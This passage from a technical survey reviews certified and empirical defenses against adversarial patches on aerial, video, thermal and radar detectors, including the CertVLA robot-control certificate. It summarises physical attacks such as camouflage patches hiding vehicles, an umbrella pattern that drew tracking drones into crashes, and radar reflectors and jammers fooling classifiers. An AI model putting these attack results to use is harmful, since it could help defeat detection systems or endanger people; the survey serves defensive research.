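| Patch limit relative to the vehicle | 121 | Yes, for patches within that limit |
| Separate tiles | 121 | Yes, if the tiles' boxes are combined safely |

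Enlarging a whole tile doesn't change the car's share of it, but in a 256 × 256 pixel crop, the car fills 1.8% of the picture and the default lines are only about 9 pixels apart at the original resolution. Enlarging the crop may also help the detector recognize a partly hidden car. The defender should draw the masks before enlarging the crop, because resizing first would spread the patch's colours into neighbouring pixels.

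The positions of the crops must not depend on anything the attacker can change. If a system first detects vehicles and then crops around them, a patch can prevent the crop by preventing the first detection.

Limiting patch size relative to the vehicle is the easiest change, because the masks stay the same. But a certificate against patches covering, for example, up to 10% of a car's bounding box does not protect against a larger pattern on a bus parked next to the car.

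Running the detector on separate tiles limits a patch's effect. A 102-pixel patch can overlap at most four of the 25 tiles in a DOTA image, so the detector's results in the other 21 stay the same. Certification has to include patches that cross a tile's edge and are only partly visible in it. The system can then pool the boxes from all the tiles and apply ObjectSeeker's pruning once, because the proof already covers any other boxes an attacker might create. Combining tiles with ordinary non-maximum suppression would need a new proof, since a confident false box from one tile could delete a certified box from another.

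Small tiles or crops also help when many vehicles carry patches. A certificate for one patch per image does not cover a fleet with a patch on every roof. DOTA images contain 67 labelled objects on average. If the defender certifies each crop separately, the guarantee covers one patch per crop. In a full car park, however, a crop large enough to show one car will often include its neighbours and their patches.

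### Patches on parked aircraft

In *Adversarial Patch Camouflage against Aerial Detection*, Adhikari, den Hollander and colleagues (2020) tried to use patches to hide parked aircraft from YOLOv2. They divided DOTA images into 1,024-pixel tiles, using 2,200 with aircraft to design the patches and 850 to test them. Because aircraft can point in any direction, the team rotated the patches randomly during optimization, which produced roughly circular patterns.

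The table gives average precision with optimized patches and with random noise of the same size. Patch sizes are relative to the width and height of the aircraft's bounding box. The evaluation treats the detector's own results without patches as the correct answers, so its average precision on the original images is 100% by definition.

| Patch | Random noise | Optimized pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of width and height, on the aircraft | 52.3% | 5.6% |
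| 10% of width and height, on the aircraft | 94.0% | 37.8% |
| 20% of width and height, beside the aircraft | 99.0% | 83.3% |

The smaller patch gives the clearest evidence that the pattern matters, because it covers only 1% of the box and random noise of the same size did little harm. A less colourful version was much weaker, and two smaller patches worked no better than one. The test was entirely digital and used a detector that is now old.

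ObjectSeeker would probably certify few aircraft against these patches. A mask could hide the smaller patch and leave almost half of the aircraft visible, but average precision fell by almost half when random noise covered just 4% of the box. A detector this sensitive would probably miss many aircraft with one side masked.

### Patches on and around cars

In *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, Du, Chen and colleagues (2021) printed patches for real cars and filmed the cars from a tenth-floor balcony and a drone. These appear to be the same trials that Woo and Lee reported in 2026, because the patch sizes, the number of video frames and the range of scores for the roof patch all match, so the results should count only once.

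Much of the effect in Du and colleagues' digital tests came from simply covering the roof. In the car park, a random pattern lowered the detector's score for the presence of a car by 51%, compared with 88% for an optimized one. Including simulated rain, snow and fog in the optimization made the patches weaker, even on test images with the same kinds of weather.

In the car park, the printed patch worked best on a blue car in the shade and worst on a white car in the sun. The blue car already had lower scores without a patch.

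Although Du and colleagues were interested in satellite images, they filmed from heights of only 40 and 60 metres. At 30 centimetres per pixel, their roof patch would cover only about 4 × 3 pixels, too few for a detailed pattern. Shrestha and colleagues account for this loss of detail when designing their decals. With 256 dots across a 2-metre decal and 5.6 centimetres of ground per pixel, each pixel is about seven dots wide, and the camera averages the dots within it. They also cite Hartnett and colleagues' earlier finding that printed attacks on overhead detectors were substantially harder than previous work had suggested.

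### Patterns on the ground

Some attacks leave the vehicle untouched. Lian, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Contextual adversarial attack against aerial detection in the physical world*, observed that detectors rely heavily on an object's surroundings and put their pattern there. *CBA*, also from 2023, uses the background in a similar way. Du and colleagues arranged three printed strips around a car so that the car could drive into position.

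ObjectSeeker handles a single pattern beside a vehicle best, because a mask can hide the pattern without hiding the vehicle. In the example tile, a pattern within 102 pixels (9.6 metres) of the vehicle counts as a close-patch, and one farther away counts as a far-patch. ObjectSeeker's certified recall is much higher for both than for patches on the object, but a small vehicle would also need closely spaced lines to benefit.

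The advantage disappears when the pattern surrounds the vehicle. Any mask that hides everything on one side of a line must then hide most or all of the vehicle to remove the whole pattern, even if the pattern is one connected piece that never touches the vehicle. The best certified results therefore apply to attacks like Adhikari and colleagues' patch beside an aircraft, the weakest placement in their table, not to Du and colleagues' strips.

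Combining masks from several sides could leave only a small unmasked window around the vehicle, but this would require many more detector runs. The detector would also have to recognize the vehicle with almost none of its surroundings visible.

### Training without the background

A recent uncertified defense suggests that detectors can learn to do this. *ARMOR* (Wang, Lau and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned YOLOv3 on 780 of Du and colleagues' street images, with everything blacked out except the cars, which had patches of random noise on their roofs. It then added ordinary images to the training because the detector had started to report background objects as cars.

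The table shows the detector's average confidence in the cars, and its average precision under the stronger of two attacks. All versions also trained with simulated weather.

| Training | No patch | Patch designed for the original detector | Patch designed for this detector | Average precision, last attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.96 | 0.36 | 0.14 | 95% |
| With random patches | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.25 | 92% |
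| With random patches and black backgrounds | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.59 | 30% |
| Full ARMOR | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 97% |

Under attack, the ordinary detector had 95% average precision even though its confidence was only 0.14, because average precision depends on how the boxes rank, and the cars still ranked above nearly everything else. At the usual cutoff of 0.5, the detector would miss most of the cars, but a lower cutoff would recover many of them with few false boxes. That may not be true elsewhere, because the test used only 63 images of one street.

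With printed patches on real cars, average confidence was 0.75 for ARMOR and 0.38 for the ordinary detector. ARMOR did worse on unpatched cars with motion blur, at 0.65 compared with 0.95. An attack that started from a random pattern reduced ARMOR's confidence from 0.62 to 0.48, so the table does not show the worst case.

Black backgrounds resemble ObjectSeeker's masks, so this kind of training might also let ObjectSeeker certify more vehicles. Wang and colleagues did not test this.

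### No certified patch results on aerial datasets

No published work appears to report certified patch results on overhead image datasets, including DOTA, the drone dataset VisDrone and the satellite dataset xView. ObjectSeeker's code is public and works with any detector, so a first test would not require a new defense. The test would need to report results by object size and state patch limits relative to the vehicle, because a limit of 1% of the image would make certification impossible for most small vehicles.

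The closest formal verification work on aerial images concerns runways. In *Verification for Object Detection*, Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2024) use interval arithmetic, as the first patch certificate did, to bound the overlap between a detector's box and the true one. They tested the method on runways seen during a landing approach and on handwritten digits. Neither task involves finding dozens of small vehicles in one image.

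## CertVLA and guarantees over many frames

The certificates described so far each cover one image, but a car or a robot acts on a continuous stream of them. Suppose a defense certifies 60% of frames, which is about ObjectSeeker's certified recall on VOC when the patch is far from the object. The chance that a run of ten frames has a certificate for every frame depends on how the failures cluster. If frames succeed or fail independently, it is

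0.6^10 ≈ 0.006

or 0.6%. If the same scenes fail in every frame, it is 60%. It could even be zero, if every run contains at least one failure.

Neighbouring video frames look similar, so certification failures probably cluster. A pedestrian who is too small to certify in one frame will usually be too small in the next. But published certified recall is measured on separate photographs, so we can't tell from it how strongly failures cluster in real video.

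### Rules for combining frames

A system could report an object only when the detector finds it in at least m of the last n frames. Certificates in m frames then protect a real object from a hiding attack. A phantom object has to appear in m frames, so the defender needs n − m + 1 frames in which the attacker can't create it. The table shows this for five frames. The percentages assume that frames are independent and that each has a 60% chance of a certificate.

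| Report an object found in | Certified frames needed against hiding | Chance of having enough | Certified frames needed against phantoms |
|---|---|---|---|
| any 1 of 5 | 1 | 99.0% | 5 |
| any 3 of 5 | 3 | 68.3% | 3 |
| all 5 | 5 | 7.8% | 1 |

Requiring a detection in all five frames works well against phantoms, because one protected frame is enough to reject a false object, but it works poorly against hiding, because the attacker needs to succeed in only one frame. The three-of-five rule is much better against hiding and still gives some protection against phantoms. If all five frames fail together, however, every rule gives 60%. The last column is hypothetical, because no published certificate appears to limit a detector's false boxes.

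The rule also has to count what the certificate guarantees. ObjectSeeker's default certificate guarantees only a box that overlaps the object, so a system that links boxes between frames only when they overlap closely may not count that box.

False alerts also accumulate over frames, which matters if a system switches to a fallback after every alert, as Zhou and colleagues suggest. They measured a 16% false-alert rate for the any-disagreement rule. At that rate, 83% of clean ten-frame runs would contain at least one false alert if frames were independent.

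### How CertVLA checks an action

*CertVLA* extends a certificate to a whole run of a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. At each query, the model receives one image from a fixed camera, one from a camera on the robot's wrist, and the state of the arm. It returns a short sequence of actions, and the robot carries out the first few before the next query.

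PatchCleanser checks whether masked predictions agree exactly. This is too strict for actions, which are lists of numbers, because covering an irrelevant corner of the table may still change a movement slightly. CertVLA therefore measures how much disagreement is normal.

It uses a covering mask set. Let Aᵢ be the action the model chooses with mask i applied, and Aᵢⱼ the action with mask j added. The distance between them is the average difference between their corresponding values, with each difference divided by the largest one possible given the value in Aᵢ. If a value can range from −1 to 1 and is 0.2 in Aᵢ, the largest possible difference is 1.2, so a change to 0.5 counts as 0.3 / 1.2 = 0.25.

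Calibration uses two separate sets of runs without an attack:

1. For each ordered pair of masks, CertVLA collects the distances from the first set and finds the value that 95% of them do not exceed. Call this value Qᵢⱼ.
2. In the second set, it divides each distance by Qᵢⱼ to get a score zᵢⱼ. (A tiny added constant prevents division by zero.) It then calculates one score for the whole run:

S = max over queries of [ min over i of ( max over j of zᵢⱼ ) ]

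For each query, the expression in square brackets finds the first mask whose action changes least under its worst second mask. The highest result across all queries determines the run's score.

The tolerance τ is the k-th smallest score among n calibration runs, where

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

and α is the share of clean runs that the user is willing to leave without a certificate. With 99 runs and α = 0.5, k is 50, so τ is the median score.

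During use, CertVLA tries the first masks in turn. If zᵢⱼ is at most τ for all second masks j, first mask i passes and the robot executes Aᵢ. If no first mask passes, the robot executes the action with the lowest score found, without a certificate. The whole run receives a certificate only if every query passes.

### The proof, the statistics and the extra condition

The theorem guarantees that when a query passes, the executed action is close to one the attacker could not influence. Let j* be a mask that hides the attack. With masks i and j* applied, the attacked and clean images are identical, so Aᵢⱼ* is the same for both. CertVLA has compared Aᵢ with every two-mask action, including Aᵢⱼ*, so the distance between Aᵢ and Aᵢⱼ* is at most τQᵢⱼ*, apart from the tiny constant.

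The guarantee holds for any patch content, even if the patch moves between queries, as long as it fits within the size limit in both camera images. Unlike PatchCleanser's check, this one also works on images that are already under attack, so a controller can use it during the run to check whether the guarantee holds.

Calibration separately guarantees that a new clean run passes with probability at least 1 − α, provided the run is statistically interchangeable with the calibration runs. This requires no assumption about how failures cluster among queries, because CertVLA calibrates on whole runs. The theorem holds for any tolerance τ, but a very large τ would allow actions far from the attack-free one.

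Neither guarantee ensures that the robot completes its task. The attack-free action comes from images with two regions blanked out, and may be a bad one if those regions hide the object the robot should pick up. Small deviations can also add up. If the tolerance allowed a sideways error of 1 centimetre per query, 20 queries could move the arm 20 centimetres off course.

To guarantee success, *CertVLA* adds a condition called dual-mask rollout correctness, which requires every run to succeed if all its actions stay within the tolerance of such two-mask actions. The paper supports this condition with tests under random masks, but a finite set of tests can't prove that it holds for every possible run.

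### Results in simulation and on a robot

The main experiments used LIBERO, a simulated benchmark with four groups of ten tasks. The table gives the average share of attacked runs in which the defended robot completed its task, followed by the share in which it also received a certificate for the whole run.

| Model | Patch: completed | Patch: completed and certified | Texture: completed | Texture: completed and certified |
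|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, retrained on masked images | 94.0% | 82.5% | 70.3% | 56.3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 94.0% | 94.0% | 78.0% | 76.8% |
| π0 | 83.5% | 61.8% | 84.0% | 62.5% |
| π0.5 | 90.8% | 76.5% | 94.5% | 88.5% |

CertVLA's certified figures count only the runs that passed under particular attacks, so they are not comparable with certified accuracy for classifiers. A different attack could make more queries fail. A guarantee in advance would require a stricter check on the clean scene, showing that for every possible patch location, at least one mask covering that location passes. CertVLA's calibration requires only one passing mask per query, wherever that mask is.

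The results are also higher than the calibration predicts, and the difference is unexplained. All the main experiments use α = 0.5, so only about half of clean runs like those used for calibration should pass. Yet one model completed its task with a certificate in 94% of attacked runs. The test runs may have differed from the calibration runs, perhaps because a defended robot acts on masked images and follows different paths.

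The texture attack puts an adversarial pattern on the surface of a 3D object, so it is the closest of these tests to vehicle camouflage. The size limit still applies, and when the pattern covers the whole object, a mask that hides the pattern also hides the object. A robot might still complete its task using the layout of the scene, but a detector can't, so the results don't provide a way to certify fully painted vehicles.

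Both OpenVLA models also performed poorly with textures on the longest tasks, completing 37% and 40% of runs, compared with 88% and 86% under patch attacks. The texture tests were all simulated.

In a physical test, the π0.5 model controlled one arm of a robot in a pick-and-place task, with ten trials per condition. The robot succeeded nine times without an attack, four times with a patch alone, and six times with a patch and CertVLA. Three of the six successes with CertVLA had a certificate. With so few trials, the improvement from four to six could easily be due to chance.

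*CertVLA* gives no running times, but the number of model runs per query follows from its algorithm. With 64 masks, as in some of its experiments, each query needs at least 66 runs, because CertVLA can never skip the second round, and at most 4,161. This much computation is a serious obstacle for robot models, which can be very large (OpenVLA has 7 billion parameters).

Even so, *CertVLA* makes progress on certified robustness over a robot's whole trajectory, which *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey published a few months earlier, had listed as an open problem.

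### Why tracking is harder

A tracker links detections from frame to frame and estimates how each object is moving. Its memory helps against brief detection failures but can preserve an attacker's influence. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019) demonstrated both effects with a common type of tracker for road traffic.

With the settings recommended for 30 frames per second, the tracker starts following an object after detecting it in 6 consecutive frames and drops it after 60 frames without a match. An attack that only hides a car must therefore work for 60 frames in a row to guarantee that the tracker drops it.

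A more effective attack briefly removes the car's box and adds a similar box slightly to one side. The tracker matches this false box to the car and calculates that the car is moving sideways. When the attack stops, the real car may be too far from the predicted position to match. The false track can then continue for up to 2 seconds, while the real car remains untracked for 0.2 seconds.

Jia and colleagues tested this digitally on 20 selected driving clips. The attack needed two to three frames on average, and almost always succeeded when it controlled three frames. A hiding attack succeeded in at most about 25% of clips unless it lasted until the tracker dropped the car's track.

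ObjectSeeker's certificate doesn't prevent this, even if it covers every frame. Suppose a car's box is 100 pixels wide and a patch creates a box of the same size 20 pixels to the right. The false box covers 80% of any masked box around the whole car, so ObjectSeeker deletes that masked box as a duplicate. The remaining masked boxes cover at most the left half of the car. A tracker that matches boxes by IoU would match the car to the false box, which has an IoU of 0.67 with the car's previous position, while the others have at most 0.5. The certificate still holds because the false box overlaps the car.

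### When the attack moves the camera

An attack can also affect later frames by changing where the camera goes. In *FlyTrap*, Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025) studied drones that follow a person by keeping the person's box the same size in the image. They printed a pattern on an umbrella that makes the tracker draw a smaller box. The drone then flies closer, as if the person were moving away. If the box shrinks to half its proper width, the drone can halve its distance to the person before the box returns to its original size.

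Some of the patterns shrink the box further as the drone approaches and its camera captures more detail. In tests on two trackers, these patterns brought the drone to within half a metre every time, although an experimenter carried it by hand for safety. Earlier versions never brought it that close.

One umbrella also worked on three commercial drones, each flown ten times. It caused the DJI Neo to crash in six flights and the HoverAir in eight. The DJI Mini 4 Pro never crashed, but in six flights it came within 9 metres, close enough for a net gun.

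A per-frame certificate compares the attacked image with a clean image from the same camera position. Once an attack has moved the drone, that comparison no longer shows where the drone would have been without the attack. CertVLA has the same limitation because its theorem compares actions at the positions the robot actually reaches.

Checking whether a track looks plausible cannot reliably replace a guarantee. PercepGuard, which checks whether a box moves like the kind of object it is labeled as, flagged 60.7% of attacks with the basic umbrella pattern. When Xie and colleagues designed the pattern to produce more natural movement, this fell to 2.8%.

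There appears to be no certified defense for trackers that follow a single object as of late 2026. The available defenses are empirical. *Robust Tracking against Adversarial Attacks* (Jia, Ma and colleagues, 2020) generates small image changes that build on earlier frames, and proposes a defense against them. *LRR* (2024) reconstructs each frame before passing it to the tracker. *Enhancing Tracking Robustness with Auxiliary Adversarial Defense Networks* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) adds a separate network trained on attacked images.

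### Certified video classification

Researchers have certified video classifiers, which assign one label to a whole clip, but apparently not against patches. *Robustness Guarantees for Deep Neural Networks on Videos* (2019) calculates how far the apparent motion between frames can change before the label might change. *When to Trust AI* (2023) describes this method as an extension of one for images. *Smooth-Reduce* (Joshi, Pham and colleagues, 2022) extends randomized smoothing to video and gives guarantees against small changes. *CertMask* mentions certified video defenses only as future work.

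Masking could in principle extend to clips. If the patch stays in one part of the picture, the defender can apply the same mask to every frame, and PatchCleanser's proof still holds. But if the patch can be anywhere in each frame, the defender needs a separate mask for each one. With 36 possible masks per frame, a 16-frame clip has 36^16 combinations, or about 8 × 10^24.

Limiting the patch's speed would reduce this number. A 32-pixel patch that moves up to 5 pixels per frame in each direction stays within a 107-pixel square for 16 frames. In a 224-pixel image, PatchCleanser's usual grid would then need masks 126 pixels wide, each hiding almost a third of every frame.

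*Efficient Decision-based Black-box Patch Attacks on Video Recognition* (2023) found that an attacker may not need to put a patch in consecutive frames. It also tested two defenses, Local Gradient Smoothing and Digital Watermarking, on every frame. Neither stopped the attack, and both made it more effective by damaging the clean video.

Even uncertified robustness is hard to compare between video models. *VCR-Bench* (2026) notes that results depend on choices such as clip length and which frames the model receives, and that the field lacks the standard tests available for images.

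### Defending only some frames

Xiang and colleagues suggest running ObjectSeeker on only some frames of a live video. Defending every tenth frame would reduce the average from 121 detector runs per frame to 13.

This can still protect against hiding if the system accepts an object found in any one of the last ten frames. At 30 frames per second, a third of a second might pass before a newly visible pedestrian appears in a defended frame, and a car at 50 km/h travels nearly 5 metres in that time. The guarantee also requires that frame to have a certificate for the pedestrian. Under the three-of-five rule, there is no guarantee, because at most one frame in any five is defended. The one-in-ten rule also makes phantoms easier to create, since a false object needs to appear in only one frame.

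Defending one frame in ten also can't guarantee the six consecutive detections a tracker needs to start a track. It could keep an existing track alive, because the tracker drops an object only after 60 frames without a detection. But an attacker can usually redirect a track in two or three frames, and there are nine undefended frames between each defended one and the next.

Choosing the defended frames at random could stop an attacker from timing a pattern on a screen to avoid those frames. It would not help against a printed patch, which is present in every frame.

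If a single frame is undefended, an attack on it may be enough to change a video classifier's label for the whole clip. In *Temporal Shuffling for Defending Deep Action Recognition Models against Adversarial Attacks* (2021), a one-frame attack that did not use a patch reduced an undefended model's accuracy from 100% to 0.4%.

Recorded video doesn't require this compromise. Defending every frame of a one-minute video at 30 frames per second would take about 70 minutes on one graphics card.

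## Thermal and radar images

A patch certificate depends on the attacker's object changing only a bounded part of the image. A visible-light camera nearly meets this condition because its lens focuses light from each point in the scene onto a small spot on the sensor. A thermal camera also has a lens, so masking can work there too. An imaging radar, however, calculates each pixel from many overlapping echoes, so one object can change pixels far from its own position.

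### What a thermal camera records

A thermal camera measures infrared radiation and usually shows warmer surfaces as brighter. Its image has one channel instead of three. The radiation leaving a surface is approximately

εB(T) + (1 − ε)B(Tₛ)

where T is the surface's temperature, Tₛ is the temperature of the surroundings it reflects, and B is the radiation that a perfect emitter gives off at that temperature. The emissivity ε is between 0 and 1. An attacker can heat or cool the surface to change T, or cover it with another material to change ε.

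Suppose a car door at 27 °C reflects a cold sky at −3 °C. If blackbody radiance grows with the fourth power of absolute temperature, paint with an emissivity of 0.9 appears to a thermal camera to be at about 24 °C. Metal foil at the same temperature as the paint, but with an emissivity of 0.1, appears to be at about 0 °C.

Patch certificates allow any pixel values inside the patch region, so they cover both methods. An infrared image's single channel makes no difference to the proof. Strack, Waseda and colleagues (2023), in *Defending Against Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks on Infrared Human Detection*, copied the channel three times to reuse a detector trained on colour photographs, and a mask can cover the same pixels in all three copies.

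### Blur, spreading heat and the colour of the mask

Heat can spread beyond the edges of a patch. In a thin metal panel, the extra temperature falls to about 37% over each distance of

√(kd / h)

where k is the metal's conductivity, d its thickness, and h the rate at which the panel loses heat. With typical values for a steel car panel 0.8 mm thick, this is about 4.5 cm. A patch 10 °C warmer than the panel would then warm it by 1 °C at a distance of 10 cm, and by 0.1 °C at 20 cm. Thermal cameras can often register differences that small, so the certificate for a patch 20 cm wide might have to cover a region 60 cm wide. Cloth and plastic conduct heat poorly and would need a much smaller margin.

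The lens adds some blur because infrared wavelengths are roughly 20 times as long as those of visible light. Many thermal cameras adjust their brightness scale to the warmest and coldest things in view. A hot patch can then darken the whole picture, much as a white patch can affect automatic exposure. A fixed temperature scale avoids this.

A black mask looks like an extremely cold object in a thermal image, so the fill value also needs some thought. The proof holds for any fixed value, but not for the average of the whole image, because the patch contributes to that average.

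Thermal images also contain less detail, so a detector has less information left after masking. Strack and colleagues tested only people more than 120 pixels tall, which corresponds to a distance of up to about 11 metres with their camera's 45-degree field of view and 640-pixel-wide images. Someone 30 metres away would be about 44 pixels tall and much harder to certify.

### Attacks and defenses on infrared detectors

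Chattopadhyay and colleagues list five physical attacks on infrared person detectors, four of them worn as clothing. The fifth, *Fooling thermal infrared pedestrian detectors in real world using small bulbs* (2021), used a cardboard panel with small bulbs to fool a detector based on YOLOv3. In *Physically Adversarial Infrared Patches with Learnable Shapes and Locations*, Wei, Yu and Huang (2023) used pieces of thermal insulation that took half an hour to make. Zhao, Xiong and colleagues (2026) report in *Knowledge-Guided Adversarial Training for Infrared Object Detection via Thermal Radiation Modeling* that such patches fooled vehicle detectors as well as pedestrian detectors.

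Strack and colleagues' defense, POD, changes only how the detector is trained. They pasted random squares onto the training images and taught the detector to recognize "patch" as a second class alongside "person". The squares contained zeros, random noise, or an inverted copy of the image underneath.

The table gives average precision for detecting people. The detailed pattern comes from an attack on colour cameras and is too fine to reproduce with heat. The warm and cold pads represent a wearable attack called HotCold Block. All the patches were digital.

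| Training | No patch | Random noise | Detailed pattern | Warm and cold pads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.0% | 64.4% | 20.7% | 36.2% |
| Random squares, no patch class | 91.9% | 84.1% | 50.9% | 65.8% |
| POD | 93.6% | 80.8% | 79.0% | 76.4% |

With POD, the pads did little more damage than random noise, so most of the remaining loss probably came from covering part of the body. POD also raised average precision against insulation patches with optimized shapes from 50.1% to 91.3%. Strack and colleagues conclude that infrared patches are less effective than researchers had believed.

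That conclusion rests on small tests of 84 images for the table and 97 for the insulation patches. Strack and colleagues report no attack designed to avoid the "patch" class. In Zheng and colleagues' tests on colour images, a similar extra class did nothing to stop phantom people.

Training only with pasted squares of zeros gave 41.1% against the detailed pattern, compared with 78.0% for inverted squares. A certified masking defense would still need training with its own fill value, but adding other kinds of squares might improve its measured robustness.

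Physical limits can make an infrared attack simple enough to check exhaustively. HotCold Block uses nine cells, each warm or cold, which gives 2⁹ = 512 patterns. For one image and one known position and size, a defender could test the detector on every pattern. Passing every test would prove the detector robust to this design there, but not to a design with more cells or temperatures.

Zhao and colleagues used the fact that some kinds of object are usually warmer than others. The brightness of cars and people changes with the weather and the time of day, but which of the two is brighter changes much less. Their training method adjusts the penalty for detection errors according to how well the predictions match the real order of brightness. On one combination of dataset and detector, it improved average robustness by 9.0% over the next-best method.

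Neither defense provides a guarantee, and there appears to be no published patch certificate for an infrared detector. ObjectSeeker would be a reasonable starting point because it works with any detector and because POD's training already improves detection of partly covered people.

### How radar forms an image

Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) makes images from an aircraft or satellite by day or night and through cloud. Doerry and Dickey, in *What is Synthetic Aperture Radar (SAR)?*, explain the principle, which comes down to four steps:

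1. The radar sends out pulses of radio waves as it flies past the scene.
2. It records the echoes. An echo that arrives one microsecond later comes from an object 150 metres farther away.
3. The radar's movement shifts the frequency of the echoes. Objects ahead return a slightly higher frequency and objects behind a slightly lower one, which shows where they are along the flight path.
4. Software combines the echoes from the whole flight path, as if a single antenna hundreds of metres long had received them. This gathers each object's energy into a small spot.

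Before the fourth step, the echo from one vehicle is spread over the recordings of many pulses and mixed with echoes from the ground around it, so a defender can't remove the vehicle by blanking out one part of the raw data.

### A bright point spreads along its row and column

The fourth step can't gather the energy perfectly, because the radar records only a limited range of frequencies over a limited stretch of its path. *Anatomy of a SAR Impulse Response* (Doerry, 2007) shows that even a single point produces a bright peak surrounded by weaker spots called sidelobes. If the recorded data fill a rectangle in frequency space, the sidelobes form a "+" along the point's row and column.

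Every real radar has some sidelobes. Without correction, the strongest has about a twentieth of the peak's power (−13 decibels). Giving less weight to data near the edges of the rectangle can reduce this to about 1/3,000 (−35 decibels), but it also slightly widens the peak.

Suppose a metal reflector returns 10,000 times as much power as the grass around it. Its strongest sidelobes are 500 times as bright as the grass, and the correction reduces them to about three times as bright. Outside the reflector's row and column, the corrected sidelobes have at most about a thousandth of the grass's power.

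A square mask over the reflector would leave these changes visible, but a cross-shaped mask could hide most of them. In a 128 × 128 image, a cross with arms 5 pixels wide hides about 8% of the pixels, and crosses for four reflectors can hide 29%. Faint sidelobes would still remain outside the mask, and PatchCleanser's proof holds only if the pixels there are unchanged. The defense would also need a guarantee against small changes across the rest of the image.

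### Transmitters can change the whole image

A jammer sends out its own signals, so its effects can appear away from its position. *Anti-jamming Method for SAR Using Joint Waveform Modulation and Azimuth Mismatched Filtering* (2023) describes jammers that record the radar's pulses, alter them and send them back to create realistic false targets. In simulations for *Photonic chip-based Reconfigurable Radar Compound Jamming Signal Generator* (2025), jamming filled a SAR image with a regular grid of false targets and could shift a cluster of them away from the jammer's position.

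Radar interference can have large effects even when it is unintentional. Ground radars that share a frequency band with the European satellite Sentinel-1 leave bright stripes in its images. Armada International's *Deliberate Interference?* reports that one radar can affect a strip 250 kilometres long and 5 kilometres wide. Its interviewees at the European Space Agency said that such interference was not infrequent. The Federation of American Scientists' *An X reveals a Diamond* describes X-shaped marks on a map from the same cause. The stripes probably cross because the map combined satellite passes in two directions.

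### Reflectors that fool target recognition

Most studies of physical attacks on SAR recognition use corner reflectors, which are metal plates joined at right angles that send a strong echo back to the radar. Lemeire, Law and colleagues (2025), in *SAIPAS*, added simulated 30-centimetre reflectors to real radar images of ten types of military vehicle. The classifier was 99.6% accurate without them. The table shows how often the reflectors made it mislabel a vehicle it had labelled correctly.

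| Reflectors | Attacker's knowledge of the radar's direction | Mislabelled |
|---|---|---|
| 4, placed at random | none | 7.4% |
| 3, optimized | none | 40.7% |
| 4, optimized | none | 69.1% |
| 8, optimized | none | 82.2% |
| 1, optimized | within 45 degrees | 47.3% |
| 1, optimized | exact | up to 99.2% |

The random placements show that bright spots alone rarely fool the classifier. The figures for optimized placements may overstate how well a real attack would work, because the simulation left out shadows and echoes that bounce between the vehicle and a reflector. Some of the test images had also been used to train the classifier. Lemeire and colleagues write that nobody has physically demonstrated such an attack on a SAR system.

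*Realistic Scatterer Based Adversarial Attacks on SAR Image Classifiers* (Ye, Kannan and colleagues, 2023) also simulated its attack, and allowed added reflectors only on the vehicle itself, where they could move with it. *Semantic Smoothing via Novel View Synthesis for Robust SAR Image Classification* (Brignac, Tian and colleagues, 2026) later used this attack to test two defenses. The first, randomized smoothing, uses 100 noisy copies of the image. The second, semantic smoothing, uses a generative model to produce ten views of the vehicle from other radar angles and takes a vote on their classifications. The table gives classification accuracy.

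| Added reflectors | No defense | Weak noise | Stronger noise | Semantic smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.0% | 99.5% | 28.9% | 94.7% |
| 1 | 59.2% | 62.9% | 14.2% | 90.9% |
| 2 | 33.5% | 33.8% | 9.1% | 88.0% |
| 3 | 30.5% | 27.6% | 7.1% | 85.6% |

Semantic smoothing works well here but has no certificate. The proof for votes from image bands doesn't apply because the reflectors can influence all ten votes. Brignac and colleagues leave attacks designed against the whole defense to future work.

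Randomized smoothing can provide a certificate but, like median smoothing, only against very small changes. If a share p of the noisy copies receive the same label, the guarantee in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) covers changes with an L2 norm of up to

σΦ⁻¹(p)

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the bell-curve function Φ used for median smoothing. The weak noise had σ = 0.002. Even with p = 99.9%, the limit is about 0.006. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a reflector that brightens one pixel by 0.5 exceeds this by a factor of about 80. Stronger noise would raise the limit, but the table shows that noise only five times as strong already ruins accuracy on clean images.

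No published work appears to certify a SAR classifier or detector against added reflectors.

### What a radar certificate would have to limit

A useful threat model for reflectors would limit the objects in the scene instead of the pixels they change. Ye and colleagues describe each reflector with seven numbers: its strength, two coordinates, length, orientation, and how its echo varies with frequency and viewing angle. They set a minimum and maximum for each. A certificate could use similar limits and also cap the number of reflectors.

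A size limit also bounds the strength of the echo. For three square plates with edges of length a, the greatest radar cross-section, which measures how strongly an object reflects radar, is

12πa⁴ / λ²

where λ is the wavelength. Lemeire and colleagues' 30-centimetre reflectors reach about 310 square metres at their radar's frequency. Doubling the edge length would multiply this by 16.

The defender could then calculate a range for every pixel. Let s be a pixel's original amplitude (the square root of its power), A the reflector's greatest possible peak amplitude, and q the fraction of that amplitude that reaches this pixel. Radar waves can reinforce or cancel each other, so the new amplitude lies between

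max(0, s − Aq) and s + Aq

For example, with s = 0.2, A = 5 and a sidelobe of q = 0.018, the range is 0.11 to 0.29. A verifier could pass these ranges through the network, as in the first patch certificate, and repeat the calculation for every small region where the reflector might be. The ranges would probably become too wide in a large network, and the calculation would need extra terms for shadows and multiple bounces.

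A certificate against jammers would need to assume limits on their number, power and signals. A limit on power alone would still allow strong interference, because a jammer's signal travels only one way. Its strength at the radar falls with the square of the distance, while an echo's falls with the fourth power. A jammer that could produce any signal could also make the radar record the image of an empty field, so no certificate could guarantee that a vehicle would be detected.

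The same distinction applies to the range-Doppler maps that many car radars produce, which plot distance against speed. A reflector mainly affects its own position and the sidelobes around it, but a transmitter can create false echoes elsewhere on the map.

An attacker's changes are simpler to limit for lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses and produces a list of points in space. A threat model can limit how many points an attacker may add, move or delete, and certified classifiers for point clouds use limits of this kind. These classifiers protect the label of one object but do not certify a detector's list of boxes.
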